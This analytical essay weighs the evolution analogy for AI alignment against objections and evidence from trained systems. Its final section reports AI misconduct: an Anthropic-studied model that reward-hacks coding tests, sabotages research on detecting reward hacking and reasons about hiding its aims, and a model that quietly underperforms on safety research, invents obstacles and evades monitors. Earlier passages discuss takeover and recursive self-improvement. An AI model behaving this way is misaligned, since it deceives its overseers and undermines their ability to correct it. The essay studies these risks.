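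Progress since then fits this description well. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so Byrnes's 2023 remark no longer holds there. AI systems can now find ideas that no person had found and build long arguments from them. But selection is unusually easy in mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which calls for judgment. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

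If models became good at judging ideas in fields without a reliable checker, they might start accumulating knowledge there quickly. This sudden gain would have a different cause from the one Pope rules out. You can also see the possibility from how models learn, without knowing anything about human evolution.

### Long chains of thought

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought (intermediate reasoning) before they answer. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether this "pretty much" meets Pope's three conditions. The chain of thought would be the inner process, like a person learning over a lifetime, and SGD would be the outer one. A reward for solving a math problem is not defined in terms of human values, and a model can do a lot of thinking between updates to its weights. If a developer used 1,000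 chains of 100,000 words each for a single update, the model would write 100 million words before SGD changed its weights.

Another commenter replied that SGD can update the model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't write a person's experiences into their children's genes. The model also starts each time with everything it learned in earlier training, including a good deal about what people value.

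When a chain of thought leads to a correct answer, SGD makes the steps in that chain more likely in future, so the weights retain useful reasoning. This kind of training therefore doesn't recreate the human bottleneck, in which death erased much of what each person had learned and a billion-fold stock of lost learning built up.

The third condition is harder to dismiss. Developers can supervise the reasoning, which evolution could not do, but they may choose to reward only the final answer, and then SGD will reinforce whatever thinking produced it. The commenter who defended Pope also expected developers to move away from reasoning in human language, because it isn't the best medium for every problem. That would make the reasoning much harder to supervise. The same commenter thought that training on the contents of the reasoning was a bad idea regardless of what happened in evolution, so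 developers may have good reason not to do it.

### The fast takeoff Pope allows

Pope thinks very fast progress is still possible. AIs could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for example by running and analyzing biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human takeoff and to leave time for experiments along the way. Mowshowitz doubts this because many copies of a human-level AI researcher, working at machine speed, might accelerate research by orders of magnitude, which he thinks would be abrupt enough.

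The first of these processes has begun. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff to estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

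A doubling is far short of Pope's factor of 100,000, which would take about 16 more doublings. So far the gains look like a fast trend with no sudden break. METR also tracks the length of task that AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Its original plot showed this length doubling every four months, or eightfold each year, and Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially. That pace is gradual enough for researchers to test many models along the way, as Pope expected, but it leaves them little time to act on what they find.

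The trend may also steepen. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs improve AIs without people, less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of a runaway acceleration afterward. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow researchers down.

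These figures don't show whether alignment would keep up, but Pope expects that it mostly would. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capabilities advances, and he doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. For instance, if developers added a system that looks up documents, they might have to retune how they train the model on human feedback, but not abandon the method. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, since a new design could make them useless. He is also more worried about AIs that choose their own training data, because he thinks data shapes a model's values more than architecture does.

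Mowshowitz replied that this misses why people expect alignment techniques to fail, which is that the techniques may stop working once models become much more capable. Pope said he was making a narrower claim, that AI-driven research wouldn't by itself break alignment. To test it, he suggested picking one technique and one advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. The experiment would be useful, but people made all eleven advances, and none suddenly produced a model far more capable than its predecessors. Even a good result would leave open whether the techniques would still work after a jump that large.

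## Selective breeding, a deliberate designer and results from trained AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the evolution analogy to a wide readership in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". The chapter opens with two aliens who watch apes on the savannah and try to guess what the apes' descendants will want. The aliens would have had trouble predicting sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage that applies the analogy to AI. Gradient descent adjusts a model according to its outward behavior and "stumbles across bits and pieces of mental machinery" that, for instance, get cheerful responses from users. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI built from such pieces to want something much stranger than what its developers had in mind.

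Contraception, which directly reduces reproduction, is a better example than sucralose of people departing from evolution's "goal". *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that selection favored reproduction, not calories. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar leads to obesity, which is bad for fertility, so a sweetener without calories moves people closer to that "goal".

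Much of the chapter is fiction, including vignettes about a company called Galvanic and its AI, Mink. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the chapter contains almost no experimental results. They have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI. But their complaint is reasonable for a chapter about what existing training methods produce.

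### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the analogy is fine for showing a newcomer that training doesn't automatically give you what you trained for. He thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Evolution wasn't trying to make creatures that would maximize genetic fitness in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to make AIs that behave well in new environments. He adds that developers can:

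- watch an AI in a very wide range of settings, including ones they design to make it fail;
- shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, instead of choosing among genomes;
- use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what happens inside a network;
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

MacAskill isn't dismissing the danger. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10%.

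The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, along with some AI examples, only to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. Their argument then relies on separate premises about the surprises in that link, which they call "complications". These premises are that some complications are hard to spot and fix, and that some appear only after an AI has done a lot of learning, reflected on itself or built other AIs. MacAskill's list is about spotting and fixing complications, so it doesn't address what Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show.

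One commenter replied that the book never makes this distinction clearly and that few readers would find it there. Even so, Gillen's version is the better argument to assess. It also relies much less on evolution, because its later premises are claims about AI research, which the human case can't establish.

Rob Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument without mentioning evolution. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that happen to balance out in training, and that current AI systems show signs of such drives. In his view, developers' patches hide the problems without fixing their causes, so a model that behaves well in one language may misbehave when the user switches to Portuguese. Bensinger grants that developers have many tools evolution lacked, but thinks these tools are very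 unlikely to be enough in a race to build superintelligence.

MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could be so confident of that. If current work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, more work, extra time and help from AI systems should all reduce the risk somewhat. Bensinger gives reasons to worry, but neither his argument nor the analogy shows how much work would be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares address the difference between evolution and gradient descent in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement. They agree with Pope and others that natural selection works on a small genome, about 750 megabytes in humans and much of it repetitive, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter. But they think this difference makes things worse.

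They reason that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. The genome couldn't hold complete instructions for faking friendship, and early humans weren't clever enough to work out when deception was safe, so the simple solution was to build people who really were good friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for that shortcut. *Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar guess about empathy. A human can predict another human by using their own brain as a model, and doing so makes them feel some of the other person's pain. An AI starts without a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside.

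This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will become kind for the same reasons people did. It also weakens the original analogy, because the more the two processes differ, the less one can learn about AI from humans ignoring genetic fitness. Developers also reward kindness, or at least the appearance of it, rather than relying on it to appear by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can learn to imitate friendliness without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. That is true of predicting text, but it doesn't settle what happens when developers then reward friendly behavior.

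Barnett and his coauthors think the human brain is the better comparison. Someone who grows up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree, so in that case you do get what you train for. The example shows that training can reliably instill values in people, but people start with similar brains, and an AI doesn't start with a brain like theirs.

### Breeding for friendliness

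Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's concerns, suggested animal breeding as a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose what they select for. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, would quite likely stay that way across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

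A later post on the forum LessWrong develops the idea using dogs. Breeders controlled the dogs' surroundings as well as their mating, much as developers choose an AI's training data and tasks. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. They also respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Nobody bred dogs to maximize genetic fitness, so it makes little sense to judge them by whether they do.

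The post argues that gradient descent should do better still. A breeder must wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts each weight directly. A dog's genome has no way to represent "what humans want from a companion", but a language model can learn the concept. Developers also have an advantage over parents, who can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding. People sometimes find that cruelty and cheating feel good, but a developer can choose not to reward either in a model.

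The example of dogs is only moderately reassuring, as the post acknowledges. A superintelligent dog might replace its owners with ones who never tired of playing fetch. Breeders produced an animal that behaves well when humans control its food and whether it can go out, but they never had to find out how it would behave with more power.

One reply to the breeding comparison mainly objects that breeding leaves out a large increase in power. People could once barely alter their world and can now remake almost anything in it, so they have many new ways to satisfy their drives. An AI that goes from answering questions to being able to take over would undergo the same kind of change. A realistic test is hard to design, because you can't safely give the AI that power, and a capable AI may not believe that a staged opportunity is real. The evolution analogy has the advantage of including this change,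 though it shows only why the change matters and not what an AI would do after it.

A MIRI staff member, speaking personally, gave a different reply. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage left their color free to vary in a way the prey couldn't see. Deliberate breeding gave bulldogs and pugs the faces breeders wanted, but also caused unwanted breathing problems. The staff member expects AI training to produce more surprises of this kind, because AI developers don't start with a familiar animal as dog breeders do, and many different internal designs could pass the same tests.

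Another commenter objected that this treats all those designs as equally likely. A good deal of theory and evidence indicates that SGD favors simple solutions, which partly explains why neural networks work on new data. On this view, what matters is which simple solution fits the training data and whether it is the one the developers want. The MIRI staff member accepted that this bias exists but doubted that it is strong enough to solve the problem. This disagreement is more useful than the one about dogs because researchers can study it in actual networks.

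### Ev comes back after 100,000 years

In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) revises the evolution analogy to meet Pope's objection. He imagines a deliberate designer called Ev, who wants humans to spread their genes. Ev writes the human genome, which gives people innate drives such as hunger and a desire for comfort. Each person then develops their own values within a lifetime, as Pope says. Ev goes away for 100,000 years and returns to find nuclear weapons, condoms and the video game Fortnite.

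While Ev was away, these people made the changes themselves by generating ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them. Nobody gave them bigger brains or new training data. Byrnes worries that an AI able to do the same would repeatedly change its own ideas and options, and that its developers might be as surprised as Ev was. The story requires only a designer who sets up a learner and a learner that then changes a great deal on its own, so it doesn't depend on SGD resembling natural selection.

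A commenter objected that Ev gave humans very crude instructions. Developers give language models a huge amount of writing about what people want, and some also train them on written rules of conduct. Another commenter argued that goals based on concepts last better than goals based on sensations. Human reward depends mostly on sensations, so a sweetener can satisfy it. A person who values human flourishing as an idea is harder to satisfy with a substitute. This fits Pope's point about the missing concept.

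Byrnes agrees that developers can hope to do better than Ev, but he asks whether an AI would still be motivated to be helpful after its understanding of the world had changed many times. He wrote that tests on early-2025 models couldn't answer this, because those models couldn't yet learn in this open-ended way. He expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but thought people would waste that time.

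Ev would probably have been less surprised if she had supervised more closely. If she had come back every 20 years, she would have had 5,000 chances to observe people and revise the next generation's drives. She would have noticed contraception within a generation, and if she could read minds, she would have known long before then that people wanted sex for its own sake.

But supervision works only while the designer can understand what she sees and still has the power to act on it. Bensinger compares gradual AI progress to giving a general one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but testing the general while he can't stage a coup may not show what he would do once he could. By the time Ev found modern humans using contraception, they might have been able to stop her from changing them. Byrnes adds that if an AI knows much more than its supervisor, it has to decide what to mention and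 how to present it. He doesn't have this concern about the way people used AI in early 2025, when the human knew basically everything the AI knew.

### Evidence from trained systems

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, argues that people should stop using the analogy and look at AI systems directly. It compares the analogy to the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people. That fact is useful for guessing about the next war, but it would be absurd to use it to estimate casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war, because even poor evidence about that war is much better. The post allows that evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, when nobody had systems like today's to examine.

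The post accepts evolution as evidence only that a mismatch is possible. It compares evolution's failure to specify an abstract goal through the genome to trying to produce a well-behaved AI system by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which nobody is trying to do. A commenter replied that evolution was never the whole argument. The underlying point, that low training error doesn't reveal what a network will do outside training, doesn't depend on the analogy, and experiments can address it.

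*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a second game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent collected more keys than it could use, much as people with plenty of food still want sugar.

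CoinRun involves one trained system in a changed setting, which Pope says evolution does not. It shows that a mismatch is possible without relying on human history. It is weaker evidence that a mismatch is likely in general, because the researchers had built levels in which "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Placing the coin randomly in only about 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at getting it, although a developer has to know what to vary. The agent's skills carried over better than its goal did, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But its abilities hadn't jumped, so the experiment can't show that alignment fails when abilities jump. The result fits Pope's rule that rewarding an act makes similar acts more likely, since every reward had followed a run to the right.

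In late 2025, Anthropic researchers studied a much more capable system in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). They gave a pretrained language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which those cheats worked. One cheat was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail it. Getting reward this way, without doing the task as intended, is called reward hacking.

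When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had not trained. When they asked it to work on code for a research project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent.

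The cheating came from a fault in the reward, as with ice cream, but the sabotage had never been rewarded. The study therefore supports the claim that serious mismatches are possible in large language models, and it makes them look more likely when developers leave tasks open to cheating. Real training tasks can sometimes be cheated on, although the researchers made misbehavior more likely by teaching the model the cheats beforehand. The misbehavior appeared as the model learned to cheat, not after a general leap in ability, so it isn't evidence for a sharp left turn. The partial success of the safety training is a good example of what Bensinger means by a fix that hides a problem.

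This result gives Pope's rule some support, because rewarding one bad act made other bad acts more likely. But sabotaging a research project resembles cheating on a test only if you think of both as things a dishonest AI would do. The researchers changed this association by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Rewarding the same acts had very different effects depending on what the model was told. This suggests that developers need to consider how the model understands an act as well as whether they reward it, which is close to shard theory's claim that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

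On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

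The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that for many of them an open refusal would arguably have been right. The behavior looks more like a recognizable scruple that the model acted on dishonestly than an alien drive. It still didn't match what the developers wanted, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This supports Gillen's separate premise that some complications are hard to spot, and it counts against MacAskill's hope that developers can catch them by watching.

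The result makes mismatches look more likely than CoinRun did, because it came from a leading company's model rather than a game built to produce a mismatch. The newer model had a problem that the older one lacked, as someone who expects alignment to get worse as abilities grow would predict. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and a gap of six percentage points on certain tasks doesn't show a general failure of alignment. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but couldn't identify the exact cause. Nobody can say whether the case fits Pope's rule without knowing whether training rewarded covert underperformance or something the model treated as similar.
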